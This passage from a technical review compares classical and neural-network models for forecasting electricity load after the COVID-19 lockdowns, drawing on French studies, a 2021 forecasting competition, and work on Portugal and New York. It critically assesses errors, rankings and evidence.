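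Wang and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could adapt to the lockdown without being given a date, an index of restrictions or a Saturday rule. They trained seven models on French daily load from 2012 to 2018, froze them, and reweighted their forecasts with 16 regressions that had different memory lengths, nearly all between 20 and 5,000 days. Each regression included a constant, so unlike an average, it could forecast below all seven models when they were all too high. ML-Poly then chose among the regressions and the original models. The RMSE during the lockdown was 1,086 MW, against 2,453 MW when ML-Poly had only the seven frozen models, and it was also lower in the quiet period before the lockdown. Like Obst and colleagues, they used observed temperatures. Their errors are for daily load, so they aren't comparable with the errors for half-hourly load.

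The later study also tested neural networks, which the first one lacked. Two of its seven frozen models were neural, a ResNet and a transformer for tabular data, but the GAM had the lowest error of the seven over the whole test from January 2019 to January 2021. The GAM's RMSE still more than tripled in the lockdown, from 947 to 3,201 MW. TabICL, a pretrained network that received all the data up to the previous day as examples, was much better than the GAM in calm times (670 MW) but hardly better in the lockdown (2,944 MW). When Wang and colleagues also gave it an index of government restrictions, its lockdown error dropped to 1,133 MW, so this input helped the network far more than recent examples alone.

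In *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models*, Lambert, Hamrouche and de Vilmarest (2023) extended the Kalman-filtered GAM to 1,344 local substations, where demand is much more erratic than the national total. They trained adaptive GAMs on a few randomly chosen substations, applied them to all the others and combined the forecasts with ML-Poly. The combined forecasts were competitive with those from individually fitted models, even in the first lockdown. The researchers treated the second and third French lockdowns as normal periods because only the first changed consumption strongly. De Vilmarest and Goude tested the same Kalman filter with a neural network outside France, in a forecasting competition in early 2021.

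## The 2021 competition on a city's electricity load after the lockdowns

In spring 2021, forecasters competed to predict the electricity load of a city whose demand had changed abruptly a year earlier. De Vilmarest and Goude won the contest, hosted by IEEE DataPort, with a mixture of models that included a small neural network. The ranking compares complete forecasting systems, built by different people, on data that none of them had seen. The winners also published the errors of their individual models before and after the change in demand. These models included a GAM and an MLP with the same inputs, and comparing their errors is the closest thing to a controlled test of the two kinds of model on pandemic data.

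### Thirty daily rounds on equal terms

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. The data came from a metropolitan utility with an average load of about 1.1 GW, equivalent to roughly a million people. Teams received hourly load and weather from 18 March 2017 to 16 January 2021. From 15 March to 13 April 2021, the organisers released one more day of data at a time. After each release, teams had about 24 hours to submit forecasts for every hour of the following day in the data. They could use load only up to 8 a.m. on the day before, so they were forecasting 16 to 40 hours ahead. The thirty days to be forecast, from 18 January to 16 February 2021, had passed two months earlier, but only the organisers had the figures.

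The teams made ex ante forecasts using weather forecasts for the day ahead, whereas the models in the French study received the observed temperature. The organisers banned outside data and kept the city's name secret, so no team could gain an advantage by adding an index of restrictions, mobility data or a calendar of public holidays.

By January 2021, every team had ten months of data from after the break to learn from. Ziel (2022), in *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, notes that the load had slowly recovered but was still below earlier years at peak hours. The contest therefore tested how well forecasters could follow an unsettled series, not how they would have coped in the first weeks of a lockdown. Farrokhabadi and colleagues warn that the methods relied on a good deal of post-lockdown data and might not withstand a new shock.

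The organisers ranked teams by MAE over all thirty days and included a persistence forecast as a benchmark. The benchmark repeated the load from the last complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Because of the 8 a.m. cut-off, its forecasts for Monday and Tuesday both repeated the previous Friday. If a team missed a day, the organisers filled the gap with the benchmark, and they disqualified teams that missed more than five days.

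The competition had 239 registered participants, and 37 teams started and 20 finished. Farrokhabadi's *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* includes a leaderboard on which the winners have a mean absolute error (MAE) of 10.84 MW, or about 1% of the city's average load. The next four teams had errors of 11.85, 11.89, 12.28 and 12.32 MW. A persistence forecast had an error of 15.52 MW, and ten of the 20 finishers did worse.

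The test lasted only 30 days, so Farrokhabadi and colleagues checked which differences between forecasts could be due to chance. They resampled the errors 500 times in 24-hour blocks and recalculated each team's improvement over persistence. Nine teams clearly beat persistence, the first five by 20 to 30% and the other four by about 10% or less. Diebold-Mariano tests on pairs of teams confirmed that the winners were better than everyone else but found no clear differences among the other teams in the top ten. A joint test of several forecasts found no difference in accuracy among places 2 to 5, or among places 6 to 10 and persistence. By that test, only five teams would be ahead of persistence.

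Five is probably the safer count, because resampling in blocks of one day ignores the correlation between errors on successive days and so understates the role of luck. Ziel, who came third, reports in a footnote that the organisers' test found no significant difference among the top three. His footnote conflicts with the organisers' published analysis and may refer to an earlier version.

### Where the neural networks placed

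The organisers summarised the leading methods from the reports that teams had to submit. *A Hybrid Deep Neural Network Architecture for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (Vilaça, Costa and Costa Filho, 2023) includes an adapted version of this summary.

| Place | Method | MAE (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mixture of autoregression, linear regression, GAM, random forests and MLP, with Kalman filters | 10.84 |
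| 2 | Matching of similar past days | 11.85 |
| 3 | Mixture of exponential smoothing, autoregression, GAMs and large linear models | 11.89 |
| 4 | Mixture of random forests and boosted trees | 12.28 |
| 5 | Deep residual networks | 12.32 |
| 6 | Not disclosed | 13.95 |
| 7 | Not disclosed | 14.20 |
| 8 | Boosted trees | 14.26 |
| 9 | Average of the same weekday in the last three weeks, times 1.02 | 14.58 |
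| – | Persistence benchmark | 15.52 |

Only two of the seven disclosed methods in the top nine contain a neural network, and only the fifth-place entry, a residual network, uses no other kind of model. Each block in a residual network adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, which makes a network with many layers easier to train. The fifth-place entry's error was 1.5 MW higher than the winners' and 3.2 MW lower than that of persistence.

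The methods that placed second to fifth were very different, but their errors were within half a megawatt of one another. Hongqiao Peng of the Guangdong power grid, who came second, divided each day's load by its peak, looked for past days of the same type with a similar peak temperature, and adjusted the result to recent peaks. Dividing by the peak removes the level of demand, much as window normalisation does in a neural network. Peng's simple method did at least as well as the deep network, and a rule that fits in one line of a spreadsheet came ninth.

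The contest doesn't isolate the effect of the model, though, because teams also prepared the data differently. De Vilmarest and Goude found that the supplied temperature forecasts were off by 3.00°C on average. Repeating the temperature from the same hour one or two days earlier gave a smaller error, 2.11°C. They reduced the error to 1.69°C by correcting the forecasts with a regression on recent forecast errors. According to the summary, the residual-network team did no preprocessing. Better temperature data may therefore explain some of the 1.5 MW difference between first and fifth place.

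All the leading teams used the latest days of data as inputs, and most also used them to update their models. Farrokhabadi and colleagues point out that three of the top four teams combined several models, with weights based on each model's recent accuracy. Combining models was not enough by itself, since the combined forecast Stratigakos submitted in *Demand Forecasting with combination of experts* had an error of 15.63 MW, slightly worse than that of persistence.

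### The third-placed mixture, without a network

Ziel tried neural networks but rejected them and built his system entirely from classical methods. He first identified holidays by looking in the load curves for fixed dates, such as 1 August and 11 December, on which demand dropped every year. He then fitted a regression to the logarithm of the load, with hundreds of inputs including holiday effects, and subtracted those effects to get a series without holidays. The regression used data from the weeks before and after each day, which is legitimate when cleaning past data.

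The size of each holiday effect depended on how much the load had varied in the previous week. On a holiday, demand falls from roughly its working-day level to its Sunday level, and lockdowns had narrowed that gap. The drop on 11 December was smaller in 2020 than in earlier years, so a fixed holiday effect would have lowered the forecast too much.

He trained four families of models on the cleaned series: exponential smoothing after removing trend and season, autoregressions on up to 528 past hours, GAMs, and linear regressions with hundreds of inputs. He estimated the linear regressions with the lasso, a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. He fitted every model on eight windows of recent data, from 28 days to about three years. The short windows cover mostly the current regime, and the long ones include several winters. Refitting on different windows is a cruder way of adapting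 than a Kalman filter, but it works for any model.

To combine the forecasts, he used Bernstein online aggregation, a relative of the ML-Poly algorithm from the French study. With absolute errors, a model's daily score is

score = (mixture − model's forecast) if the mixture was too high, and the negative of this if it was too low

so, as with ML-Poly, a model earns credit for pulling the mixture towards actual demand. The weights grow exponentially with the accumulated scores, after a deduction for models whose scores swing widely. Separate weights for each of the 24 hours would be noisy, and common weights for the whole day would be rigid. Ziel therefore smoothed the weights across neighbouring hours and chose the amount of smoothing every day from recent performance.

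For 1 February 2021, the procedure selected five models: three lasso regressions (two trained on about three years of data and one on under three months), a GAM trained on seven months, and an exponential smoothing model. The GAM's forecast was too low that day and the smoothing model's was too high, so they corrected the bias of the other models, as the Saturday forecast did in France. Over the test period, the best single model, a lasso regression, had an error of about 12.5 MW, compared with 11.89 MW for the mixture.

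Ziel reports that neural networks and boosted trees had rather low accuracy and did not improve the mixture. He suspects that the main effects in this task, past load and season, are linear. He may be right, but he gives no errors for the networks and doesn't describe how he tuned them. Other people's boosted trees and residual networks came within 0.5 MW of his score, so his experience is weak evidence about what such models can do, though stronger evidence that a specialist can reach the same accuracy without them.

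### The winners' models before and after the break

De Vilmarest and Goude trained an autoregression, a linear regression, a GAM and an MLP on data up to 1 January 2020, with a separate model for each hour of the day. The autoregression used only past load. The GAM and the MLP used the same inputs, so different inputs do not explain any gap between their results. The linear regression also had cloud cover, air pressure and wind, so its results partly reflect those extra inputs.

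They then added an "intraday correction", which predicts each model's next error from its errors in the last 24 available hours, like the ARIMA correction of the GAM in France. The models need this because each one forecasts a single hour of the day and otherwise relies on load from that same hour one or two days earlier. With the correction, a forecast for 8 a.m. can use an observation from 25 hours earlier instead of 48.

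This small correction helped much more after the lockdowns than before them. In January and February 2020 it lowered the MLP's error from 21.2 to 20.6 MW. In the 2021 test it cut the error by 57%, to 16.7 MW, which implies an error of about 39 MW without it. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gives the GAM's error as 48.3 MW without the correction and 22.7 MW with it. These errors are printed in GW, but the whole city uses only about 1.1 GW, so the unit must be MW. The paper also describes the correction as a static Kalman filter. If so, even the "offline" models below contain a small part that keeps learning, although their main weights are fixed.

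The next table gives each model's MAE in MW with the intraday correction. The first row covers the two months before the break, and the other rows cover the thirty days of the competition.

| Period and adaptation | Autoregression | Linear | GAM | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020, offline | 27.0 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 20.6 |
| 2021, offline | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| 2021, static filter | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
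| 2021, static filter with break | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| 2021, dynamic filter | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| 2021, dynamic filter with break | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| 2021, variances set on 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 2021, VIKING | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| 2021, mixture of the seven versions | 14.4 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.9 |

The error levels in the first two rows aren't comparable. The autoregression's error almost halved between early 2020 and early 2021, which the lockdown can't have caused in a frozen model. The 2021 weeks were evidently easier to forecast from recent load, perhaps because the 2020 test began on New Year's Day or covered more changeable weather.

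The ranking of the models changed after the break, however. Before it, the GAM was best, followed by the linear model, the MLP and, far behind, the autoregression. In 2021, with the same frozen weights, the autoregression came first and the MLP second, while the GAM and the linear model had errors 6 MW larger than the MLP's. Only the autoregression beat the persistence error of 15.52 MW. As in France, the model that relied least on weather and calendar information lost the least accuracy when behaviour changed.

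The frozen MLP clearly held up better than the frozen GAM, although the two had the same inputs. De Vilmarest and Goude don't explain why, but one possible cause is the trend. The GAM and the linear model add a fixed amount of load every day, and in January 2021 they were extending that line a year beyond their training data. The MLP's S-shaped units flatten out beyond the training range, so its trend may have levelled off. The network may also have learned to rely more on recent load. Either would be luck specific to this network and this series, so it wouldn't show that networks have a general advantage.

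### Adapting the last layer of a network

To adapt the MLP, de Vilmarest and Goude used the fact that its final step is a weighted sum. If h₁ to h₁₀ are the outputs of the ten units in its second hidden layer for a given day, the forecast is

ŷ = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θ₁₀h₁₀

They froze all the earlier weights, so the network converts each day's inputs into ten numbers in the same way as before the lockdown. The θ's can still change, and because the formula is linear in them, the Kalman filter from the French study applies without modification. It revises these ten coefficients after each new observation, just as it revises the multipliers on the effects of a GAM.

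As with the GAM, a few weeks of observations are not enough to learn hundreds of weights but may be enough to adjust ten. However, the network can then only recombine features it learned from the 2017–2019 data. For example, if the ten units respond in nearly the same way to 7 a.m. on a cold Monday and on a cold Tuesday, no choice of the θ's will separate these mornings when people begin to treat them differently.

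The comparison doesn't include a fully retrained network, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost by freezing layers. The only models that de Vilmarest and Goude refitted from scratch every day were random forests, which average many decision trees. The plain forest had an error of 15.0 MW, barely better than persistence. Each refit used all the data since 2017, so data from before the lockdowns still dominated the fit.

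### How the filter's settings decide the ranking

De Vilmarest and Goude tried five fixed settings for the Kalman filter's two variances, one for the noise and one for the daily changes in the coefficients. The choice of setting had a larger effect than the choice between a GAM and a neural network.

With the static filter, which assumes constant coefficients, the GAM beat the MLP by 5.9 MW. Adding a break on 1 March 2020 made three of the four models worse, and the MLP's error rose to 35.4 MW, more than twice that of persistence. Adding a break had worked very well in France, where the test period began on the day of the break, but the competition's test period began ten months later. The static filter weighs all days after the break equally, so its coefficients in January 2021 were probably still an average over lockdown, summer and autumn.

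The dynamic filter lets the coefficients drift at rates estimated from data before 2020. With this filter, the MLP had the lowest error, at 13.0 MW, against 14.9 for the linear model and 15.3 for the GAM. Adding a break reduced the errors to 12.3 for the MLP, 13.6 for the linear model and 14.3 for the GAM. Taken alone, these results suggest that an adapted network forecasts best after conditions change.

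The estimated variances, which set how fast each coefficient can change, may explain part of this lead. In the GAM that de Vilmarest and Goude show as an example, three of the seven coefficients had a variance of zero, and the one for smoothed temperature had a variance 64 times as large as the next largest. The response to temperature apparently varied most before 2020, so the filter could adjust that response but little else, although the lockdown changed other things too. In the MLP, each of the ten units mixes all the inputs, so changing a few coefficients changes the response to every input. This explanation is only a guess, since de Vilmarest and Goude report no variances for the MLP.

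The ranking changed when De Vilmarest and Goude gave every coefficient the same, larger variance and set its size using data from 2020. The linear model's error dropped to 11.2 MW, the lowest of any single model, while the GAM and the MLP tied at 12.4 MW. The MLP had led only while the classical models were adapting too slowly. De Vilmarest and Goude add that equal variances were not the best choice on the data before the competition, so this setting isn't a safe default.

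None of these gaps has a reported significance test, and all were measured over the same thirty days. They also come from a single network design, with no figures on how much the results vary with the random starting weights. With different days or starting weights, the GAM or the MLP could easily lead by a few tenths of a megawatt instead of tying.

### Learning the variances from the data

In the French study, a person had to tell the filter when to adapt faster. De Vilmarest and Goude tried to automate this with VIKING, short for Variational Bayesian Variance Tracking, which estimates the two variances every day along with the coefficients. It assumes that

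- load on day t = θₜᵀxₜ + noise with variance exp(aₜ)
- θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + a random step with variance exp(bₜ) in each coefficient
- aₜ and bₜ take small random steps of their own, with variances ρₐ and ρ_b

where xₜ is the list of effects, or of hidden-layer outputs for the MLP. The exponentials keep the variances positive. A large error can mean either that the day was unusual or that behaviour has changed. If large errors keep coming and a shift in the coefficients would account for them, the estimate of b rises and the filter takes larger steps. When the errors shrink again, b can fall.

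Suppose demand falls from 100 to 70, as in the earlier example, and the model's only effect is a constant. If the variance of the daily change is 1% of the noise variance, the filter settles into correcting 9.5% of each error, and its forecast is still off by 14.9 a week after the fall. If the two variances are equal, it corrects 62% of each error, and the forecast is off by less than 0.1 after a week. With fixed variances, the forecaster has to choose one of these speeds in advance, while VIKING can in principle move from one to the other when the break comes.

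The exact joint distribution of θ, a and b is intractable, because the three become dependent after the first observation. VIKING approximates it with the product of three normal distributions, one for each, chosen to minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It updates the coefficients using the current estimate of the variances, then updates the variances using the new coefficients, and repeats.

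For all four models in the competition data, VIKING's error was within 0.3 MW of the error with variances set on 2020 data. VIKING did not use the date of the lockdown or need a separate search for a variance, but someone still has to set its starting values and the speeds ρₐ and ρ_b. According to Doumèche and colleagues, the winners picked these by hand while watching performance in 2020 and 2021. De Vilmarest and Goude developed the method during the contest and improved it afterwards, so the figures in the table are for a later version than the one they competed with.

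With VIKING, the GAM and the MLP were 0.2 MW apart. With a poorly chosen filter, the same network ranged up to 35.4 MW.

### Mixing the models, and changing the mixture by hand

The last row of the table is the most realistic one for comparing model types, because a forecaster in January 2021 could not have known which row would turn out best. For that row, De Vilmarest and Goude used ML-Poly to mix all seven versions of each model, including the offline one, with weights based on recent performance. The errors were 11.4 MW for the linear model, 11.7 MW for the GAM and 11.9 MW for the MLP. With this weighting, the type of model hardly mattered, except that the autoregression had a larger error of 14.4 MW because it lacked weather data.

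Mixing all 28 versions gave an error of 10.9 MW, compared with 11.2 MW for the best single model. The paper doesn't report a mixture without the neural network, so the network's contribution is unknown.

The winning mixture they submitted was larger. They started with 72 candidate forecasts, added them one at a time according to which most improved accuracy in the last month before the test, and kept eighteen. Three of these were the MLP's forecasts of the 60th, 90th and 99th percentiles, the levels that demand should stay below 60, 90 and 99% of the time. The MLP's ordinary forecast was not included. The percentile forecasts are too high by design, so they probably served to pull the mixture upwards when the other models were too low. The eighteen also included a version of the Saturday forecast, which had done the reverse in France.

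During the contest, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing their procedure. After a week they removed two forecasts that contained a bug. For 1 and 2 February they averaged their mixture with a random forest and a persistence forecast, then dropped the persistence forecast because it had made the results worse. For 5 February they lowered the midday forecast by 3.8% because the models had overestimated the load on that date in the previous three years. For 8 February they replaced the mixture with a single linear model that had done well the week before.

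If they had kept their first procedure unchanged, their error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. Their interventions added 0.33 MW, which is most of the gap between second and fifth place. They concluded that they "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness". Utilities face the same temptation to switch to a model after a week of good results. A week includes each day of the week only once, but it may seem like plenty of evidence after a break, when no long record under the new conditions exists.

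### Results obtained after the data were public

The organisers published the data with the results, and researchers have since reported lower errors. Vilaça and colleagues trained a network that passes the data through convolutional layers and then an LSTM. They report an MAE of 2.36 MW, less than a quarter of the winners' error, and conclude that deep networks are better than the classical methods used in the competition.

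Vilaça and colleagues' error of 2.36 MW doesn't support that conclusion, because their network solves a much easier problem. It uses the last 24 hours to predict the next hour, whereas the contestants had to forecast 16 to 40 hours ahead. Load changes fairly smoothly from one hour to the next, and each new observation corrects any error in the level of demand after only an hour. To judge the result, a reader would need the error of an autoregression or a GAM at the same horizon, which the paper doesn't give.

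They also gave the network an input that marks lockdown periods, which the contestants had to do without or infer from the load. The LSTM without convolutional layers had an error of 2.53 MW, so adding those layers helped little. The convolutional network alone had an error of 94 MW, six times that of a day-ahead persistence forecast. Its training probably failed, since a working model would be unlikely to do so badly one hour ahead.

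Doumèche and colleagues kept to the original task and reached 9.9 MW with a method that isn't a neural network. Like the Kalman-filtered GAM, it assumes that the effects of the inputs keep their shape and change in size:

load = h₀(t) + (1 + h₁(t)) × g₁(x₁) + (1 + h₂(t)) × g₂(x₂) + … + noise

Here the g's are the effects learned before the break, and each h describes how an effect has grown or shrunk over time. The Kalman filter treats these changes as random daily steps, whereas Doumèche and colleagues treat them as smooth curves built from sine and cosine waves, with a penalty on rapid variation. They can then compute all the curves with one matrix formula, and they update the curves as new data arrive. On a graphics processor, the computation is fast enough for them to try hundreds of penalty settings in under a minute.

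They did this in two steps, which helps to separate the causes of the improvement. First they kept the winners' choice of inputs and effects but replaced the GAM versions in the winners' mixture with their own, which gave an error of 10.5 MW. Then they searched for better inputs and settings, and a single model reached 9.9 MW. When they resampled the thirty days as the organisers had, this model beat the winning entry with a probability above 90%.

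Results like these deserve less weight than the live ones, even when the researchers are careful. Suppose that twenty groups each try a method as good as the winners', and that chance variation over the thirty days shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 MW. On average, the best of the twenty will beat the winners' expected score by about 0.9 MW, and that result is the most likely to be published in a journal. The contestants had to commit to every forecast before they saw the outcome, and the leaderboard also lists the ten teams that lost to persistence.

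Doumèche and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning their settings on data that end on 18 January 2021, when the test begins. But they knew which method had won, and one of them, Yannig Goude, had been on the winning team. They could also start from the published account of what had worked, including the corrected temperatures. Their reduction in error from 10.84 to 10.5 MW is no larger than what the winners lost through their own changes. An error of 9.9 MW during the competition would have won by a clear margin. Because that result came later, it mainly shows that an additive model with slowly changing effects could still be improved on these data, and that a lower error did not require a neural network.

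## Deep networks on grid load in Portugal, New York and New England

De Vilmarest and Goude's network was small, and by the time of the competition it had ten months of data from after the break to adapt to. Other researchers have tested larger networks on the load of whole grids, some of them in the spring of 2020. They mostly compared networks with one another, so their results are more useful for choosing a network and its inputs than for comparing networks with classical methods.

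### Portugal in 2020: three networks without pandemic data

*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) forecasts Portugal's national load a day ahead in 15-minute steps, or 96 values per forecast. It compares N-BEATS, an LSTM and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). The TCN's filters take inputs spaced further apart in each successive layer, so a few layers can cover a week of data. No network received information about the weather or the pandemic. The LSTM and the TCN received the date and a marker for holidays, but N-BEATS did better without them and used only past load.

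Pelekis and colleagues first trained the networks on data from 2009 to 2017, chose the settings using 2018 and tested on 2019. N-BEATS had a MAPE of 2.00%, the LSTM 2.09% and the TCN 2.24%. They then retrained the best version of each on data up to the end of 2018, validated it on 2019 and tested it on 2020. The weights stayed fixed through 2020, but the latest load entered the input window every day, so the models could still follow part of a fall in demand.

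The 2020 errors appear only in a bar chart, split by season and without printed values. They rose clearly in spring and summer. In spring, which included the lockdown from mid-March to early May, the LSTM and N-BEATS lost the most accuracy and the TCN lost much less.

Pelekis and colleagues suggest that the TCN lost less accuracy because it was "underfitted", meaning that it had learned the patterns in its training data less fully than the other two networks. This could help when a pattern weakens. Suppose load normally rises by 20 from Sunday to Monday, and one network has learned to add 20 while another has learned to add only 16. In a normal week the first network is exact and the second misses by 4. If the rise shrinks to 8 under lockdown, the first misses by 12 and the second by 8. But underfitting can also do harm after a break, because a network that gives too little weight to yesterday's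 load stays closer to the old average, like an autoregression with a low coefficient.

The study ran only the best version of each type on 2020 data. Running the less accurate networks as well would be one way to test whether underfitting protects a network. The LSTM had errors of 2.09 to 2.57% in 2019, depending on its size and input window, so if underfitting does protect a network, the worst LSTM should lose less accuracy in 2020 than the best.

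The networks also differed in window length and calendar inputs, but neither difference explains the result. N-BEATS used ten days of past load and the TCN used seven, so the N-BEATS window took longer to fill with lockdown data. The LSTM, however, also used seven days and lost more accuracy than the TCN. Calendar inputs can't be the cause because N-BEATS had none and the TCN did.

Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the 0.24-point gap between N-BEATS and the TCN in 2019. In a follow-up on the same country, *A comparative assessment of deep learning models for day-ahead load forecasting*, Pelekis, Seisopoulos and colleagues (2023) trained 30 copies of each network that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies' errors had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points for N-BEATS and 0.09 for the TCN. If the spread was similar in the first study, the 2019 gap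 is only about 1.5 standard deviations of the difference between two such networks, and the TCN may not have been underfitted. The first study recommends the TCN to grid operators who want one model without constant monitoring and retraining, but one country and one pandemic year are limited evidence for that recommendation.

The first study's baseline that isn't a neural network was pattern sequence forecasting, which sorts past days into groups with similar load curves, finds earlier occurrences of the most recent sequence of groups, and combines the days that followed into a forecast. It had an error of 3.33% in 2019, although the comparison was uneven because only the networks received each new day of load during the test. Pelekis and colleagues did not run this baseline on 2020, so for the pandemic year the study only compares the three networks with one another. Any or all of them may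 have been less accurate than a GAM or a forecast that repeats the last comparable day.

### Portugal in 2021: networks that had seen a lockdown

The follow-up used hourly load and added two networks, an MLP and a temporal fusion transformer (TFT). The TFT combines an LSTM with attention, which weights past time steps by their relevance to the forecast. All five networks used only past load. Pelekis and colleagues chose the settings by performance in 2020, trained the final networks on data from 2013 to 2020, and tested them on data from 2021.

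| Method | MAPE in 2021, average single network | MAPE in 2021, median of 30 networks |
|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 2.43% | 1.90% |
| MLP | 2.44% | 2.02% |
| TFT | 3.36% | 2.17% |
| TCN | 2.52% | 2.22% |
| LSTM | 2.63% | 2.23% |
| Same day of last week | 4.29% | – |
| Previous day | 6.52% | – |

All the networks had much lower errors than the two naive forecasts, and N-BEATS and the MLP did better than the others in a significance test. Taking the median of 30 copies lowered the error of N-BEATS by 0.53 points, while the best and worst of the five networks' medians were only 0.33 points apart. Combining many copies of a network therefore mattered more than the choice of network. The naive forecasts are weak benchmarks, though, because neither repeats the last day of the same type, unlike the benchmark in the 2021 competition.

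Pelekis and colleagues find it notable that the networks did so well even though the pandemic had strongly affected the validation year. But that year was also in the final training data, so the networks had examples of lockdown load to learn from. The test year included Portugal's second strict lockdown, which began in January 2021 and started to lift in March. In a regression of the errors on season, holidays, time of day and temperature, winter raised the error by 1.04 points for N-BEATS and 1.56 for the TCN, compared with summer. Spring and autumn each added less than half a point.

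The researchers attribute the winter errors to electric heating. The second lockdown fell mostly in the same months and may also have contributed, but the regression can't separate the two effects. The TCN had the largest winter increase of the five networks. This gives no support to the idea that a TCN is generally robust to lockdowns, though it doesn't refute the result from 2020, because the training data and settings had changed.

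### New York: weekend data, case counts and mobility

Wang and Wang (2021), in *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, tested a classical method, ARIMA, alongside an MLP, an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM). They trained the models on hourly load and weather in New York state from January 2017 until the stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020, then forecast the next ten weeks a day ahead.

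The study reports that ARIMA could not "produce meaningful results", drops it from the analysis and gives no errors for it. It also doesn't describe the model's seasonal terms, whether the model received weather data, or how often it received new load data. In France, an ARIMA model without weather data had an error of 5.44% in the first month of lockdown, close to the LSTM's 5.32% in New York. The two grids aren't directly comparable, but ARIMA did well enough in France that the New York set-up was probably flawed, for instance because it lacked a daily or weekly season. The study can't support a claim that networks beat ARIMA.

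The table gives the MAPE of the three networks. The first row covers the period before the order, and the other rows cover the ten weeks after it.

| Training data | Input besides load | MLP | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All days (tested before the order) | Weather | 2.97% | 3.22% | 2.78% |
| All days | Weather | 4.48% | 5.32% | 4.85% |
| Weekends only | Weather | 4.04% | 3.85% | 4.13% |
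| Weekends, updated weekly | Weather | 4.08% | 4.26% | 4.04% |
| Weekends, updated weekly | Mobility | 4.84% | 5.21% | 5.26% |
| Weekends, updated weekly | Case counts | 7.15% | 5.38% | 8.05% |

Without any changes, the networks' average errors rose by a half to three quarters after the order, but some days were much worse. Between about the 40th and 60th day, in May, the daily error of all three networks went above 10% at times. It is odd that the worst days came so late, when the input window had been filled with recent lockdown load for weeks, and Wang and Wang don't explain it.

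Their first remedy was to train the networks only on weekends from before the order, on the theory that a weekday at home resembles a weekend. They compare every result with the LSTM's 5.32%, the worst of the three starting points. Each network still improved on its own starting point, the MLP by 10%, the GRU by 15% and the LSTM by 28%. The method needs no lockdown data, so a forecaster could have used it on the first day.

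In the French study, by contrast, treating every day as a Saturday gave the worst forecast in the first month and was useful only in a mixture. The results may differ because the French GAM learned its Saturday rule from years in which each Saturday followed a busy Friday, so it probably kept subtracting the usual drop into the weekend. Networks trained on both Saturdays and Sundays would be less prone to this error, because Sundays follow a quiet day.

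Wang and Wang then added each new week of lockdown data to the training set. This made the LSTM worse and barely changed the other two. In the seventh week the errors jumped with every choice of inputs, apparently because of the sixth week's data, though the researchers leave the cause to future work. Retraining all of a network's weights on a few unusual weeks is evidently riskier than adjusting ten coefficients in its last layer, as de Vilmarest and Goude did.

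Testing mobility and case data as inputs required the weekly updates, because neither existed before 2020. The mobility data came from Google and measured how much visits to workplaces and time spent at home had changed since January and early February 2020. The case data were daily confirmed cases and deaths. Wang and Wang conclude that mobility improved the forecasts slightly and that case counts did not help.

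The conclusion about mobility depends on comparing all three networks with the LSTM's 5.32%. The MLP and the GRU had larger errors with mobility data than they had at the start. More importantly, mobility and case counts replaced the weather data instead of being added to it. The study shows that weather was the most useful of the three inputs, which is unsurprising for electricity load. To measure what mobility adds, a researcher would have to compare a network that uses load, weather and mobility with one that uses only load and weather.

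Case counts probably did so badly because their relation to demand changed. In the first weeks, cases rose while load fell, so a network could learn that many cases mean low load. New York's cases then peaked in April and declined while people were still at home. A network that had learned the earlier relation would forecast a recovery in demand too soon. The counts were also far outside the range of the older training data, where Wang and Wang had set them to zero.

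Mobility data are also published late, which a test on stored data can easily miss. Google first published its reports in early April 2020, almost two weeks after New York's order, and the data in each release were already some days old. Wang and Wang acknowledge that such data can't help immediately after an order, but they don't describe any allowance for the publication delay. They imitated a day-ahead weather forecast by shifting the recorded weather by 24 hours. This appears to be equivalent to a perfect forecast, so the results in the weather rows are probably somewhat better than an operator could have achieved.

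### Mobility and joint training across regions

Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) had proposed mobility data as a forecasting input by June 2020, in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They argued that the usual inputs of weather, time and past load don't capture a sudden change in social and economic activity, whereas data on people's movements do. But each region had only a few weeks of mobility data from the pandemic, too little to train a network.

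Their solution was to train on several regions jointly, so that a network for one region could learn from the others. Joint training provides more days of data and also helps the network separate the effect of mobility from that of the weather. In a single region, mobility fell once, in the same weeks as the weather grew warmer and the heating season ended, so a network can easily confuse these influences. Other regions locked down on different dates, to different degrees and in different weather. The separation is still imperfect, because restrictions in the United States and Europe all began within a few weeks of one another.

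The researchers tested four versions of a neural network in twelve regions: the original network, that network retrained on recent data, one with mobility data, and one with both mobility data and joint training. They report that the last version outperformed conventional forecasting methods by more than a factor of three. All the models were neural, so "conventional" here means a network without mobility data rather than an ARIMA model or a GAM.

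This gain also combines the effects of several changes. The original network had neither recent training data nor mobility data, and the earlier French results show that updating alone can remove much of the error after a break. Comparing the retrained network with the one that adds mobility data is a fairer measure of what mobility contributes. Comparing separate and joint training of that network then measures what the other regions contribute.

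Chen and colleagues used each day's mobility data to forecast the next day's load. This timing works for an ex ante forecast only if the mobility figures are available the same evening, and Google's were not. They did not compare their model with an adaptive GAM that used the same mobility data. Such a GAM might have gained little from the data, just as the French models gained little from road traffic data, because a model that updates its coefficients every day already adjusts to the fall in activity through the load itself.

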